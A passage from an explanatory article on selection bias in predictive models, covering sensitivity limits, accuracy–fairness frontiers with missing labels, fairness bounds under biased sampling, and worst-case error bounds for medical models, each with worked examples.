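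The two limits also differ when some people are certain to be selected. In the running example, every negative in a0 is selected, so their odds of selection are infinite and no finite Λ is large enough.

### Choosing the limit

The data don't determine Γ or Λ, so someone has to choose a value. One approach is to find how large the limit must be before a decision becomes uncertain. The table gives these values for the running example's sample at a threshold of 0.5.

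| People | Share positive, sample | Possible shares if Γ = 2 | Decision becomes uncertain at |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0, high score | 0.44 | 0.22 to 0.72 | Γ = 1.13 |
| a0, low score | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.10 | Γ = 10.5 |
| a1, high score | 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.90 | Γ = 2.5 |
| a1, low score | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.40 | Γ = 2.5 |

Γ has to be at least 4.2 to allow for the selection that took place in a0. At that value, the decision is uncertain for everyone except the low scorers in a0, so a model that minimises its worst-case loss would report a probability of 0.5 for all of these people. This makes the classifier useless for a1, even though a1's records are complete. Since the worst case is worked out separately for each combination of features, it should be possible to set a different Γ for each group.

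The direction of the bias matters as well as its size. The limits on r ruled out under-representation of negatives, which gave a clear reason to accept high scorers in a0. Γ allows selection to work in either direction, so the robust model becomes less confident about these people but does not correct its excessive pessimism.

Researchers have several ways to choose a plausible value:

- **Compare two samples.** Sahoo and colleagues suggest training on one hospital's data, seeing which values of Γ work well at another, and then reversing the two.
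- **Leave out a recorded feature.** Jin and colleagues drop each feature in turn, see how much the estimated odds of treatment change, and assume that an unrecorded cause has a similar effect.
- **Use an experiment as a benchmark.** In a study of job training, eligibility was random, which gave separate bounds on the effect. Jin and colleagues chose the smallest Λ for which their own lower bound was no higher than the experiment's.

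Each of these gives at best a rough estimate of the size. An unrecorded cause may have a stronger effect than any recorded feature, and two hospitals may have the same bias.

The choice can change decisions. In the job-training data, a policy that ignored unrecorded causes would train almost everyone, while the robust policy increasingly favoured people with more education and lower previous earnings as the limit rose.

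### Improving a classifier without knowing the missing labels

If we set no limit, the range for the loan example is 41% to 91%, which is too wide for us to decide whether to accept the applicants. But sometimes we can still show that one algorithm is better than another.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies the accuracy–fairness frontier. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other algorithm does better on one of three measures without doing worse on another. The measures are the error rate in each of two groups and the gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions. The frontier matters in American employment law, where a hiring practice that disadvantages a group can be unlawful if an equally useful alternative would do less harm.

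When labels are missing, both the algorithm's errors and the frontier are uncertain. The solution is to fill in every missing label with the existing algorithm's decision, which assumes it was right about everyone whose outcome is unknown. This is the hardest case for a competing algorithm, so if one still reduces errors in both groups without widening the gap, it does so whatever the missing labels are.

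Suppose a lender's algorithm rejects applicants with a certain kind of file. Two groups of equal size each include 100 such applicants. In each group, earlier loan officers accepted 70 of them, of whom 55 repaid and 15 defaulted. Rejecting these applicants is wrong for at least 55 of the 100. Accepting them is wrong for at most 45, even if all 30 with unknown outcomes would have defaulted. So accepting them removes at least 10 errors per group and raises both groups' acceptance rates by the same amount.

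In this example, a change is certain to help when recorded outcomes contradict the algorithm for more than half of all the people concerned, including those without a recorded outcome. The earlier loan example does not meet this condition. If an algorithm rejected all 1,000 applicants, only the 410 recorded repayments would contradict it. With a limit of Λ = 4, a change would be certain to help, because at least 55% of the applicants would repay.

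Liu, Molinari and Velez prove that finding an alternative reduces to a convex optimisation problem with two variables, however many features there are. When the existing algorithm cannot be on the frontier, the solution gives a new algorithm that reduces both groups' error rates by at least a guaranteed amount without increasing the gap. No other algorithm that is at least as fair can guarantee more. The proof covers yes-or-no labels and algorithms that don't use the group directly. It also requires recorded examples of both labels, and members of both groups, for essentially every kind of file, so it doesn't apply when some features always led to rejection in the past. They have not yet applied the method to real data.

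### Classifiers with a fairness guarantee

Sometimes selection depends only on recorded variables, but we don't know how common their values are in the population. Zhu and colleagues use consistent range approximation to calculate how unfair a classifier could be in any population that fits the sample, the causal graph and any available outside statistics.

It starts with a set of recorded variables C that, together with the group and any admissible attributes, makes the features independent of selection. The causes of selection always work, provided that the dataset records them. If the fairness standard is demographic parity and a1 has the higher acceptance rate, then without outside data

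gap ≤ (highest acceptance rate in a1 at any value of C) − (lowest acceptance rate in a0 at any value of C)

Suppose selection depends on where people live. In the sample, a classifier accepts 60% of group a1 in the city and 50% in the countryside, compared with 50% and 40% of group a0. The true gap in acceptance rates between the groups could be as large as 60 − 40 = 20 points, if all of a1 lived in the city and all of a0 in the countryside. If a census shows that half of each group lives in the city, the gap is exactly 55 − 45 = 10 points. Partial outside data give an upper bound between these two values.

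The bound can be too wide to be useful. In the running example, selection depends on the label, so C is the label. The correct rule accepts 80% of positives and 20% of negatives in each group. The real gap in acceptance rates between the groups is zero, but without outside data it could be up to 60 points, because group a1 might be almost entirely positive and group a0 almost entirely negative. To guarantee a gap of zero, a classifier would have to accept positives and negatives at the same rate, which here means ignoring the score.

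An unlabelled list of everyone's scores in each group would give the exact gap. Alternatively, we could use equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates among positives, because the sample gives those rates correctly.

To train a classifier, Zhu and colleagues add the upper bound to the training loss as a penalty. In their tests without outside data, the gap in equal opportunity on unbiased data was below 5 points for all three real datasets. Reducing the permitted bound to zero lowered the F1 score by about 8% on Adult and by less than 1% on the law-school and mortgage data. When the standard was demographic parity, partial outside data raised the F1 score of a perfectly fair classifier on Adult from 0.52 to 0.59. The method also produced a fair classifier on mortgage applications from two Louisiana parishes, even though the public census figures it used didn't match the data exactly.

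The guarantee covers fairness but not accuracy, because the rest of the training loss still comes from the biased sample. If only 20% of the positives in each group enter the sample, training would still produce a classifier that rejects everyone. That classifier is perfectly fair but, as shown earlier, only 50% accurate in the population.

### An upper bound on the error of medical models

Hospitals need to know how badly a model might perform on patients unlike those in its training data. Hundreds of American hospitals, for example, used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis. Its developer reported an AUC of 0.73, but researchers at Michigan Medicine measured 0.63 on their own patients.

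Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, calculate an upper limit on such a model's error in the population. They divide the causes of selection into two sets. For the first, C₁, population data are available, as they often are for age and income. For the second, C₂, only averages and variances are available. They assume that the features and the label are independent of selection once we know C₁ and C₂, and that everyone has some chance of entering the data. Then

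error in the population ≤ sample average of (w × φ × loss)

w = P(c₁) / P(c₁ | S=1)

φ = (highest value of P(x, y | c₁, c₂, S=1) for any c₂) / P(x, y | c₁, S=1)

The weight w corrects for C₁ in the usual way. The factor φ allows for C₂ by using an upper bound. The share of people with features x and label y in the population is an average over the values of C₂, so it can't exceed the share at the value of C₂ where such people are most common.

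The bound is looser than necessary because φ uses the worst value of C₂ separately for each combination of features and label. Suppose C₂ is whether a patient has a job, and two combinations account for all the model's mistakes.

| Patients | False alarms | Missed cases | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a job | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Without a job | 5% | 20% | 25% |

The formula adds the highest figure in each column, 10% and 20%, to get 30%, but no mixture of these patients can have an error rate above 25%. Using the highest total error at each value of C₁ would give a tighter limit under the same assumptions.

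The method must also identify which variables belong in C₂. It fits a selection model whose weights make the sample match the population's averages or variances, and keeps the variables whose coefficients are clearly different from zero. In simulations, it found most of the right variables. It excludes the label and the features used for prediction, so it doesn't cover selection that depends directly on the label, such as the selection in the running example.

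Liu and colleagues tested the bound on 255,612 participants in All of Us, with simulated selection. They measured error with the log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions heavily. The bound was at or above the true loss, within a small tolerance, in 97% of tests, and was 0.06 above it on average. The best alternative was at or above the true loss in 82% of tests. However, the alternatives were weighting methods designed to estimate the loss rather than bound it, so they can be expected to fall below it sometimes.

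A more realistic test treated the emergency patients of one American hospital as the biased sample and All of Us as the population. For predicting high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the bound was close to the model's actual loss in All of Us and better than the alternatives. All of Us consists of volunteers, so the test shows how well the bound works for a broader dataset, but not necessarily for the whole country.

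The bound can also be too low, which is more dangerous than being too wide. This happened in simulations with small samples or strong selection, where some kinds of people were missing from the data, so the formula couldn't account for them. One suggested warning sign is a large design effect, which is the number of records divided by the effective sample size. A cautious user might want it to be well below 10. In one set of simulations, it was about 50 to 70 for a population of 1,000 and between 1 and 4 for a population of 100,000.
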